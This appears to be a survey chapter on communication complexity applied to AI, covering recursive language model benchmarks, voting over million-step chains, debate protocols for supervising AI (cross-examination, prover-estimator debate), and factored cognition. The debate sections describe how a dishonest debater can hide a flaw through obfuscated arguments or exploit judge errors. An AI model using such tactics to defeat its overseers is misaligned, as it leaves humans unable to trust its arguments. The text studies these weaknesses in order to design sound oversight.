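The number of calls grows like (n/s)² for n items and s items per call, so doubling the number of items a call can read cuts the number of calls to about a quarter. If three clauses can conflict even when no two of them do, the designer can split the clauses into 152 blocks of up to 66 and make one call for each set of three blocks, which takes 573,800 calls.

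These numbers assume that any combination could matter. For the inner product of two lists of 10,000 marks, the designer knows in advance which marks belong together, so 100 calls that each read 100 pairs are enough. If clauses can conflict only when they mention the same term, the workers can sort them by term and then compare only those that share a term.

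## Recursive language models on long inputs

In the contract example, the designer planned every call in advance. A recursive language model plans its own calls while it works. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, proposed the method for inputs that are too long for one call or that one call handles badly. It puts the shared-input setting into practice, since any call can receive any part of the input:

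1. The system stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session. The top-level call, or root, sees the question, the input's length, a short excerpt and instructions for accessing the rest.
2. The root writes code. The code can search the variable, cut slices from it and send those slices to further model calls, including from inside a loop.
3. The answers from these sub-calls go into new variables. The root sees only what its code prints, and the system shortens long printouts.
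4. The root writes more code until it marks a variable as the final answer.

Each call still has a limited context window, which limits the number of turns. If the window holds 272,000 tokens and every turn adds 5,000, the root has at most 54 turns. But the root can read any slice, start any number of sub-calls in one turn and build variables of any length. A loop of a few lines can start a thousand sub-calls, while a model that had to write out every request would soon fill its window. As in HCH with pointers, the root can use a variable's name to pass on text it has never read.

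The code also has no reading limit, unlike the workers in earlier sections. In one run, GPT-5 had to find the winner of a beauty pageant in 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. Its code searched all of them for keywords and found a promising article. A sub-call then read the article and returned the name, and two more sub-calls checked the answer. The run cost about eight cents. But code can only match text, so any step that depends on meaning still needs a model call.

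### Three benchmarks and their scores

Zhang and his co-authors chose tasks in which the work grows at different rates as the input gets longer. S-NIAH hides one phrase or number in unrelated text, so the amount to find stays constant. OOLONG lists general-knowledge questions, each with a date and a user number, and the model has to say, for example, whether more of the questions call for a number than for a description. It has to assign each question to one of six categories itself, so almost every line matters and the work grows linearly. OOLONG-Pairs uses the same data, but the model has to list every pair of users that meets some condition, and the number of pairs grows quadratically.

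GPT-5 alone does well on S-NIAH until the input exceeds its context window of 272,000 tokens. Its OOLONG scores fall as inputs get longer, and its OOLONG-Pairs scores fall at even shorter lengths. The table gives scores out of 100 and average costs per task from the paper's 2026 revision. The OOLONG inputs have 131,000 tokens and the OOLONG-Pairs inputs 32,000, so both fit in GPT-5's window. Qwen3-Coder is an open-weight model with 480 billion parameters.

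| | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) | 36.0 ($0.06) | 0.1 ($0.05) |
| Code without sub-calls | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 43.5 ($0.32) | 17.3 ($1.77) |
| Recursion depth 1 | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 48.0 ($0.61) | 23.1 ($1.02) |
| Recursion depth 2 | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) | 26.0 ($1.03) | 19.0 ($1.61) |
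| Recursion depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) | 32.0 ($0.80) | 21.1 ($1.67) |

At depth 1, sub-calls are ordinary model calls. When GPT-5 is the root model, they go to the smaller GPT-5-mini. At greater depths, a sub-call can have its own Python session and make further sub-calls.

On OOLONG, GPT-5 did worse with code alone than with no code. Zhang and his co-authors observed that models without sub-calls fell back on keyword rules, which categorise questions poorly. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the rise from 56 to 58 between depths 1 and 3 amounts to about one task.

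Other ways of giving a model access to a long file may work as well as a recursive language model. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports results for GPT-5 on 199 OOLONG tasks averaging 629,000 tokens. The model alone scored 59.2, the recursive language model 64.4 and a coding agent in the style of OpenAI's Codex 71.8.

### What the pairs task requires

The conditions in OOLONG-Pairs apply to each user separately, so the task is less like finding conflicts between clauses than it sounds. Ten of the 20 queries ask for pairs in which both users meet the same condition, such as having at least one question about a number or a location. The other ten ask for pairs in which one user meets condition P and the other meets condition Q. The program can list all the pairs from two bits per user, one for whether the user meets P and one for whether the user meets Q, so no model call has to read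 two users' questions together.

In one Qwen3-Coder run, sub-calls categorised almost 800 questions in batches of 100, so the amount of text they read grew linearly with the input. Code did all the combining. It grouped the categories by user, found 131 users who met the condition and paired them in a double loop, which took a few thousandths of a second.

The run still failed. The model had the list of pairs in a variable but kept checking it and repeated the whole process five times. It finally returned a wrong answer that the root had written itself.

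The quadratic part of this task is the length of the answer. The 8,515 pairs formed by 131 users take up about 128,000 characters, while the whole input has about 77,000. A model without code has to write out this list token by token, which probably accounts for much of GPT-5's score of 0.1. Code alone raised the score to 43.9, and sub-calls raised it further by improving the categories. An error about one user affects every pair that includes that user, so if the sub-calls miss 5% of the users who qualify, the list lacks almost 10% of the pairs.

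The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about questions that a model can answer only by reading two items together. The pair-covering count from the previous section would apply to those questions, but not at 32,000 tokens, where a single sub-call could read the entire input.

### When deeper recursion hurts

Greater recursion depth raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs from 58 to 76, although this result comes from only 20 queries. For Qwen3-Coder, increasing the depth from 1 to 2 lowered the OOLONG score from 48 to 26. Zhang and his co-authors attribute this drop to syntax errors, which Qwen3-Coder often makes. At depth 2 the sub-calls also write code, so they can make these errors too.

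Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the experiment with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The OOLONG inputs were shorter, at 1,024 to 65,536 tokens.

| | DeepSeek, S-NIAH | Kimi, S-NIAH | DeepSeek, OOLONG | Kimi, OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 100 | 0 | 86.6 |
| Recursion depth 1 | 85 | 90 | 42.1 | 60 |
| Recursion depth 2 | 70 | 90 | 33.7 | 55 |

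On S-NIAH, DeepSeek averaged 3.6 seconds alone, 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2. In one depth-2 run, it had to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text but instead listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics. Kimi sometimes returned code that would print the answer instead of the answer.

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink, but the evidence for a difference between depths 1 and 2 is weak. Each condition had 20 samples and a single run, so one sample is worth five points. Between those depths, Kimi's drop on OOLONG equals one sample and DeepSeek's fewer than two. DeepSeek scored 0 without recursion, but Wang found that it had worked out the answers and given them inside long explanations that the scoring did not accept, so the rise to 42.1 may mostly reflect better formatting. Kimi's large drop at depth 1 is stronger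 evidence that the method can harm a model that already handles the input well.

Neither S-NIAH nor OOLONG needs a second level of recursion at these lengths. The root model can solve OOLONG by splitting the list into batches, having sub-calls categorise the entries, and counting the results in code. Further levels only add opportunities for error.

### Training models to use separate contexts

These models had no special training for recursion, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small six-layer transformers to evaluate nested expressions. One example is add(square(double(2)), 1), which equals 7 because all arithmetic is modulo 10. Their models use no Python session. They follow a design from *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), in which the model marks a subproblem and a new context opens containing only that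 subproblem. The parent context receives the answer but none of the working.

For comparison, Yang and his co-authors trained the same network to read the full record of steps, as in ordinary chain of thought. Both versions were almost perfect on records of up to 595 tokens, the longest in training. On records 1.5 to 2 times that length, the recursive version was right 99.6% of the time and the chain-of-thought version 14.2%. Beyond five times that length, the recursive version was right 76.4% of the time and the chain-of-thought version 9.7%, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing a digit.

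A model that sees the full record can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the answer during training. Yang and his co-authors prove that this is a risk whenever some rule that uses the full record fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem. If the shorter rule still got every training subproblem right when it saw only that subproblem, it would be one of the rules it is supposed to be shorter than, which is impossible. So it must get at least one training subproblem wrong when the rest of the record is removed.

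In this task, the parent needs only the child's result, a number modulo 10 that fits into four bits, so hiding the child's working does no harm. The experiment shows that separate contexts can help a model learn a task that already splits into parts exchanging only small messages.

In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, a follow-up to the original paper, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained models that do use a Python session. They trained on OOLONG-Pairs inputs of 8,000 tokens and tested on inputs of 32,000. They also trained on OOLONG inputs of 32,000 tokens and tested on inputs of 256,000. In both cases, the recursive model's scores on long inputs rose along with its training scores, but the plain transformer's long-input scores did not rise with its training scores.

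They also tested depth on chains of four tasks. The model had to solve each task to receive the next, so, as in pointer chasing, it could not work on them in parallel. Their trained model, RLM-27B, solved 55.2% of the chains when it did all four tasks in one context. Prompting it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh recursive call lowered this to 47.2%, but training it to do so raised it to 77.5%. RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the tasks when it got them one by one, so it would solve all four about 90% of the time if they were independent. Separate contexts therefore recovered much of what the model had lost by doing all four tasks in one. The same training lowered the score of the underlying model, which had not learned to solve the individual tasks reliably, from 19.3% to 9.9%.

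### A million steps with 32-bit states

Some long computations need very little information at each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

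Each call to GPT-4.1-mini received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The rules fix the order of the disks on each peg, so a position only records which of the three pegs each disk is on. The 20 disks have 3^20 possible positions, about 3.5 billion, so 32 bits can encode one. The smallest disk moves every other turn, and the previous move shows whether it moves next. On the other turns, only one legal move involves a different disk, so no call needs any earlier history.

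Even with an error rate of one in 1,000, a chain of a million moves would almost certainly fail. The system therefore made several calls for each move and accepted a reply once it had three more votes than any other. It also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, since these were more often wrong.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree. Reversing every vote in a sequence that ends with the right reply ahead by k gives a sequence that ends with the wrong reply ahead by k, and the reversed sequence is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. This holds for every such sequence, so the odds that the right reply wins are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the odds are almost a billion to one, and the chance of getting all the moves right is about 99.9%. With p = 0.99 and the same k, that chance is only about 34%,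 but raising k to 4 brings it to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

The actual run made no errors. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, and in two preliminary runs on 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, some steps were much harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and misformatted replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

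Short messages make this kind of voting practical because two calls that get the same move right return identical results. If each call made 10,000 moves with the same error rate per move, only about one reply in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and the votes would hardly ever agree.

Meyerson and his co-authors acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle, and they gave the model the strategy, so the experiment tests only whether calls can carry out a known plan. The plan also has to keep the notes passed between calls short. The equality bound implies that a chain of calls comparing two long texts in one pass, without randomness, needs notes as long as a whole text, and every call that copied those notes could introduce an error.

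## Debate: two helpers who see everything and a judge who reads a few bits

A chain of calls needs long notes to compare two texts because no single call sees both. An untrusted helper who has read both could save most of this work. If two texts of a million bits differ, the helper can send a position where they differ and the first text's bit there, which takes 21 bits. The holder of the first text checks that the bit is right, and the holder of the second checks that the second text has a different bit there. If the texts are the same, nothing the helper sends can pass both checks.

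### What a certificate can prove

Theorists call such a message a certificate. In *On the Combinatorial Lower Bound for the Extension Complexity* (2017), a Prover who sees both inputs sends the same certificate to Alice and Bob, and each accepts or rejects it after looking only at their own input. If the answer is yes, there must be some certificate that both accept, and if it is no, at least one of them must reject, whatever the Prover sends. The nondeterministic communication complexity of a question is the number of bits these certificates need.

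In the contract example with 10,000 terms, a helper can prove that there is a conflict by sending the 14-bit number of a term that Alice and Bob have both marked. Without a helper, they need 10,000 bits to be certain of the answer.

A certificate that there is no conflict needs 10,000 bits. The fooling set for disjointness pairs each set of terms with its complement, which gives 2^10,000 pairs. If two pairs shared a certificate, Alice and Bob would also accept it when one of them held a set from the first pair and the other held a set from the second. At least one of the two ways to combine the pairs like this contains a conflict, so each pair needs its own certificate. In general, certifying a conflict takes on the order of log n bits, and certifying that there is none takes on the order of n bits (*Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity*, 2026).

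If a helper names no conflict, Alice and Bob learn nothing, because the helper may want the contract signed. They can instead ask a helper who gains from finding a conflict. If that helper names a term, they check their two marks for it, which brings the total to 16 bits. If the helper would have found any conflict that existed but names none, then there is no conflict.

For inner product, where the answer is whether the number of terms with both marks is odd or even, neither answer has a short certificate. The inputs for which Alice and Bob both accept a given certificate form a rectangle, and by Lindsey's lemma a rectangle whose cells all have the same answer has at most 2^n cells. Each answer covers about half of the table's 4^n cells, so a certificate for either takes at least n − 1 bits, or 9,999 in the example.

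Two opposing helpers can still settle the question for a judge who reads only 18 bits. The helper who claims "odd" writes down the running parity of the matches after each term, ending with "odd". If the true total is even, at least one running parity is wrong, and the other helper names the position of the first wrong one. The judge reads that position (14 bits), the running parities just before and at that term (2 bits), and the two marks there (2 bits). Alice and Bob alone would need 9,989 bits to be right 51% of the time.

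### Counting what the judge reads

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could supervise AI systems by having two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the code and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. They trace the function together until they disagree only about which version of a library is in use, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the code.

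*Debate is efficient with your time* measures how much the judge has to read. The debaters and the judge all know a yes-or-no function f of an n-bit input x. One debater argues that f(x) = 0 and the other that f(x) = 1. They take turns writing bits until the debate reaches a length fixed in advance. The judge then reads some bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each after seeing the ones before it, and decides who wins. The rules are valid if the debater who is right can always win, whatever the opponent writes. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest limit on the number of bits the judge reads for which valid rules exist. Only bits the judge reads count towards this limit, whether they come from the input or the transcript.

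The paper's formal definition does not give the debaters the input. This must be a slip, because the next page states that both debaters see the input, and the proofs require Alice to write out values that depend on it.

### Walking down the circuit

The first method adapts Karchmer and Wigderson's walk down a circuit of AND and OR gates. Alice still chooses which way to go at each AND gate, and Bob chooses at each OR gate, but they now both see the same input.

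If the output is 0, Alice can keep the walk on gates with value 0, and if it is 1, Bob can keep the walk on gates with value 1. The walk therefore ends at an input bit, or the negation of one, whose value equals the output.

The judge reads one bit per level to find out where the walk ended and one more for the input bit, so debate query complexity is at most the circuit's depth plus 1. The shallowest tree for the parity of 2^20 bits has 40 levels, so the judge reads 41 bits. But if a million-gate circuit is one long chain, in which each gate takes the previous gate's output as an input, the judge has to read about a million bits.

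### Cross-examination

For deep circuits, it is better to let Alice write out the whole computation and have Bob point to a mistake, as the two helpers did with running parities:

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate.
2. Bob names one gate.
3. The judge reads the name of the gate, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs. If the gate reads directly from x, the judge looks up those bits of x.
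4. Bob wins if the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, or if he named the output gate and Alice wrote a 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

If f(x) = 0, Alice writes the true values and Bob has nothing to point to. If f(x) = 1, she loses at once if she writes a 1 at the output, so she writes a 0, which is false. Bob names the first gate, going up from the input, where her value is false. That gate's inputs have their true values, so the mistake is visible there.

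For example, the parity of 1011 is 1. One gate computes the parity of the first two bits, another that of the last two, and a third combines them, so the true values are 1, 0 and 1. Alice needs the last value to be 0 and might write 1, 1 and 0. Her third value is consistent with the other two, but her second is wrong because the last two bits are both 1 and their parity is 0, so Bob names the second gate.

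Naming a gate takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates, and the three values take three more bits, so debate query complexity is at most log₂(size) + 3. For a circuit of 2^20 gates, the judge reads 23 bits, however deep the circuit is.

### Every input bit must be within the judge's reach

A judge who reads ℓ bits always starts at the same position. The second position depends on the first bit, so it has at most two possibilities, the third has at most four, and so on. Across all possible debates, the judge can therefore read at most 2^ℓ − 1 different positions. If an input bit were not among them, flipping it could never change who wins. So if f depends on all n input bits, 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least n, and ℓ must be greater than log₂ n.

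For the parity of 2^20 bits, the judge must read at least 21 bits. A circuit can compute this parity with just under 2^20 XOR gates, so 23 bits are enough with cross-examination, and the minimum is between 21 and 23. Workers with private fragments had to send a report from every fragment. In a debate, the judge may read only one or two bits of the input itself, but the debaters must be able to direct the judge to any input bit.

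Letting the judge toss coins saves at most a few bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* proves that a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 17 here. For each position i, there are two inputs that differ only there and have different answers. If Alice argues as she honestly would on the input with answer 0, and Bob argues as he honestly would on the other, the resulting transcript is possible for both inputs, so the judge can tell them apart only by reading position i. A judge who reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits can reach less than an eighth of the positions.

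An older result seems to contradict this, but its judge also has the whole input, and only the bits read from the debate are counted. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) prove in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that, with the right format, a judge who tosses on the order of log n coins can decide who won a debate from a constant number of its bits. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, shortens the transcripts for this format until they are only slightly longer than the circuit that the judge in an ordinary debate would use.

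### Which questions log n bits can settle

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input, even if it takes exponentially long. These problems include working out who wins many two-player games. PSPACE/poly also gives the computer a polynomially long piece of advice that depends only on the input's length. *Debate is efficient with your time* proves that a function is in PSPACE/poly exactly when its debate query complexity is at most a constant times log n.

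Chandra and Stockmeyer showed in 1976 that debates of polynomial length, with a judge who reads everything, can settle every problem in PSPACE. The new proof applies cross-examination to that judge. After the debate, Alice writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, and Bob names a faulty gate. If the computation has m gates, the new judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, which is O(log n) when m is polynomial in n.

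For the other direction, suppose the judge reads at most a·log₂ n bits. The judge can then reach fewer than n^a positions, and we can delete every round that lies outside them. A debater whose later moves depended on a deleted round can imagine some reply by the opponent and continue. The remaining debate has polynomial length, and a polynomially long table of what the judge reads next can serve as the advice.

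The number of queries depends on the constant in front of log n, so the paper's conclusion that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, is too optimistic in general. If the original judge's computation has n³ gates, cross-examination takes 63 bits for an input of that size. For most functions, debate hardly helps. A judge who reads ℓ bits follows a plan that takes about ℓ·2^ℓ bits to write down, and there are 2^(2^n) functions of n bits, so nearly all of them require ℓ to be close to n.

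It would be very hard to prove that a specific problem in NP needs much more than log₂ n bits. By the cross-examination bound, a lower bound of log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that the problem's circuits have at least 8n gates. The best proven lower bound for an explicit function is about 5n gates.

### What the judge's count leaves out

In the debate about a circuit of 2^20 gates, the judge reads 23 bits, but Alice has written more than a million bits. The walk down a circuit has a much shorter transcript, one bit per level, but it works well only for shallow circuits.

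The debater who is right must also be able to find the error. When cross-examining Alice on an explicit circuit, Bob can find it by evaluating the circuit himself and comparing results, which takes him about as much work as it took Alice. For PSPACE problems in general, the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that in the original proposal the honest side might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps.

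Finally, the judge must get the last step right, and the debaters choose which step that is. If the judge would misjudge just one of a million gates, Bob can name that gate, so a low average error rate does not protect an honest Alice.

### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters would not write out every step of a long argument. In a recursive debate, Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks one he thinks is false, Alice splits that one, and they continue until the judge can check what remains. This keeps the transcript short, but Bob has to know where the flaw is.

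Suppose x is the product of two large primes and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that x is not prime without finding a factor, so he knows that at least one of her subclaims is false. To find out which one, he would have to work out which range contains a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for such numbers. Alice cannot do this either, but she does not need to. This is now known as the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in debate experiments.

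Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided it by making the debaters write out the complete argument. An honest debater with limited computing power can then win, but the debate loses the advantage of covering only a small part of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in June 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob is the estimator, who only gives probabilities. He starts with a probability for the original question, and then each round works as follows:

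1. Alice predicts whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together, these imply a new probability for the current claim.
3. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction that Alice predicted, she earns an amount proportional to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she pays.
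4. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimate. Alice also gets a small reward at the start that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

Suppose Alice's claim requires ten subclaims to be true, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. By his account, the whole claim is certainly false, but each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she can earn very little.

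Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that needs only moderately more computation than hers and gives estimates she cannot distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. His computation grows with 2^(3q), which is already about a billion for ten subclaims, so q has to be small. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by a procedure that needs the true answers and that nobody could run in practice, so training would have to find such a strategy some other way.

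Bob can raise the same doubts about an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still say that exactly one is false, and each of his estimates is again off by only ten points. The protocol cannot distinguish this case from the previous one. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice therefore needs a decomposition that is ρ-stable for a small ρ. This means that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε, even if the errors tend to occur together.

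A claim that needs all q of its subclaims to be true is only q-stable, but one that rests on a majority can be much more stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, at least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late in the debate gains more than she lost earlier.

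The protocol needs stability only to accept true claims. If Alice argues for a false claim with an unstable decomposition, Bob can still keep her reward low. But the protocol also rejects correct arguments that depend on every step, as mathematical proofs do, unless Alice can find a more stable argument for the same claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for the rest.

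The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained a mistake because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects this by bounding the error of each sub-answer separately.

### Sampling a subclaim instead of estimating it

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next round. After d rounds, a human judges the remaining claim.

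To measure sensitivity, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable. Bob then picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would reverse it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. If the sum of all the weights is at most ρ, Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even though he doesn't know which answers are false. Over d rounds, he catches her with probability at least ρ^(−d).

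If 50 of 99 studies support a claim, one mistake reverses the majority, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. With a limit of 4, Alice would lose immediately. If about two thirds of the studies support it, she stays within the limit. With five rounds of such majorities, each run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/1,024, and about 4,700 runs catch it with 99% probability. The full tree has 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, claims at the bottom.

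The protocol saves no work if every step must be right. If Alice repeatedly halves a computation of 2^20 steps, each split has a sensitivity of 2, so 20 rounds guarantee only a one in 2^20 chance of finding an error. If Bob knew where the error was, he could lead the judge to it in a single run.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for each individual question. In their protocol, each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does. This should make training easier.

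They also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what a human would decide is to ask. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the claims at the bottom are different, then for any checker that asks m questions, there is a set of bottom claims that it almost never asks about and whose answers, if different, would reverse the conclusion. To be right 99% of the time, the checker needs m to be at least 0.98·ρ^d, or about 1,000 in the example with five majorities. This holds even if the checker sees the whole tree and Bob helps it honestly, because m includes any questions Bob asks to find the error himself.

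Arguments that tolerate some errors may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs protocols with a single untrusted prover for computations that use human judgements. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the result still holds when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic formula. The computation must also be fixed at the start, whereas in a debate Alice can choose her decomposition as she goes.

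With thousands of runs, small errors by the human judge matter. If the judge is always right, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that her claim was false. But if the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in 1,000, an honest Alice will almost certainly lose at least one of 4,700 runs, and a dishonest Bob can make this happen more often by picking the kinds of claim that the judge tends to get wrong.

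## What the bounds say about human judgement

A debate ends with a person judging one small claim, and an HCH tree consists entirely of people each making small judgements. What short messages can convey partly determines whether such judgements can together match what an expert does over months of thought.

### Thinking by subproblems

The case for factored cognition starts from how people ordinarily think. Someone who multiplies 12 by 17 in their head usually splits the problem into 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, which they can do directly, and then adds 170 and 34. Someone choosing a present for a friend asks what the friend's hobbies are, and then which useful things for those hobbies the friend doesn't know enough about to choose well. On this view, a person who thinks for a year is also working through subproblems, so a tree of workers only divides up the work that one mind already does.

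A good subproblem has a short answer. A chess player who studies one possible move for ten minutes may need to remember only that it is terrible, whereas an hour of general thought about the position produces more observations than a short message could hold. Under the counting rule for residual functions, the length of a message likewise depends on how many different results could matter to the rest of the work, not on how much effort went into them. For the same reason, three software teams can each write 300,000 lines of one program, as long as each needs to know only how to call the others' parts.

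People who accept this account can still doubt that HCH would work. Suppose that understanding a problem better leads to better questions, so that each answer multiplies a worker's progress by 1 + c. With c = 0.1, a worker who has time for 20 questions multiplies their progress by 6.7. Someone who thinks for years might gain only a thousandth as much from each question but ask a million of them, which multiplies their progress by about 10^43. Nobody has measured c, and an answer from a large subtree may be worth far more than a moment's thought. But if the model is roughly right, a worker with one hour is limited mainly by how few times they can ask a question, hear the answer and ask another.

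### The meeting objection

One objection compares thought to a meeting where most people stay quiet until somebody proposes an idea they have already tried without success. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other parts of the programmer's mind watch for exceptions, such as file paths. In factored cognition, the objection goes, each person presents a report and leaves, so they can't respond to anything that comes up later.

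Suppose a million topics might come up, and each of 1,000 people would speak up about 50 of them. Someone who reports before hearing any topics must identify all 50 of theirs, which takes at least 783 bits by the counting rule, or 783,000 bits for the whole group. If everyone stays and the meeting raises 30 topics, announcing the topics takes 600 bits, and on average only one or two people have anything to add. As in pointer chasing, a message can be much shorter when its sender has heard the question.

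HCH can get a similar result by asking 1,000 new copies about each topic as it comes up, but this takes 30,000 calls, and each new copy has to read its fragment from scratch. In some versions of HCH, a parent can ask the same copies further questions, which avoids the rereading.

The translation leaves out much of the objection. Real people don't carry a list of 50 topics, and they may recognise a problem only when they put several remarks together. The theorems also assume that someone who knows the function designed the protocol in advance, whereas the objection is partly that nobody knew what to ask. A meeting can also fail because the person who should have spoken up didn't notice. The numbers support only the narrower claim that reports written before the topics are known must either be long or leave things out.

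Critics add that companies face this problem every day. An engineer may fix a laser problem by changing an algorithm, so ten people who design a product together keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not do the same. Supporters reply that copies of one person share a goal and that one well-rehearsed protocol would serve all of them, while a company has to train each employee. They also point out that companies achieve things that individuals can't. The critics accept that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, but argue that HCH has to divide every sub-question of a hard problem, and that a single one that people cannot divide may stop it.

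### People working in ten-minute turns

*Relay programming* tests whether people can solve a hard problem by taking short turns. Each person works for about ten minutes, writes down what they have found and hands the notes to the next. An early proposal used the puzzle of finding the smallest cube for which exactly five permutations of its digits are cubes. One researcher, who was fairly hopeful about factored cognition, predicted before anyone had tried the relay that it would take at least 50 times as long as one person working alone. A five-hour problem would then need at least 250 hours, or 1,500 turns.

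In the experiment described in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, one participant sometimes received a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases spent the whole turn reading it. The participant made the most progress when the notes named a specific task. For one problem about primes, the task was to write a fast primality test, which a person could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. According to another account, progress mostly did not accumulate, and a relay often ended when one person ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone.

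These difficulties arose because people lacked time to read and understand the notes. The lower bounds for private fragments do not explain the difficulties, since everyone could read the whole problem, which was only a few sentences long, and the notes could be as long as the writer liked. The primality test worked well because the rest of the program needs only a yes or no for each number, however complicated the test is.

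The relay is also weak evidence about HCH. Its participants were different people with little practice at the format. They worked in a chain and could not delegate sub-questions. If one person can solve the problem in a single turn, a long relay mainly raises the chance that such a person takes part.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza study a format with more preparation. A developer might receive a short description of a function and a partly finished version, and must then identify, test and add one more behaviour. Advocates hope that new developers will get started sooner and projects will move faster. In this example somebody has already divided the program into functions, so the format tests whether people can carry out a decomposition more than whether they can find one.

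### Hard inputs and typical inputs

Even where a lower bound applies, it may depend on inputs that rarely occur. *Distributional complexity* is the fewest bits a deterministic protocol can exchange and still be right with probability at least 1 − ε when the inputs follow a given probability distribution μ.

Yao proved in 1977 that the distributional complexity for the hardest μ equals the complexity of randomised protocols with shared coins. The distributional complexity can't be higher, because a randomised protocol chooses among deterministic ones at random, and at least one of these must err on inputs from μ no more often than the average. It can't be lower either, by the minimax theorem for two-player games.

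A randomised lower bound therefore implies that some input distribution is hard, but people may not meet that distribution in practice. The table compares fair coin flips with the hardest distribution, for inputs of 10,000 bits on each side and an error of at most 1%.

| Question | Fair coin flips | Hardest inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 1 | 1 |
| Equality | 0 | about 7 |
| Disjointness | 0 | more than 2,000 |
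| Inner product | 10,000 | 10,000 |

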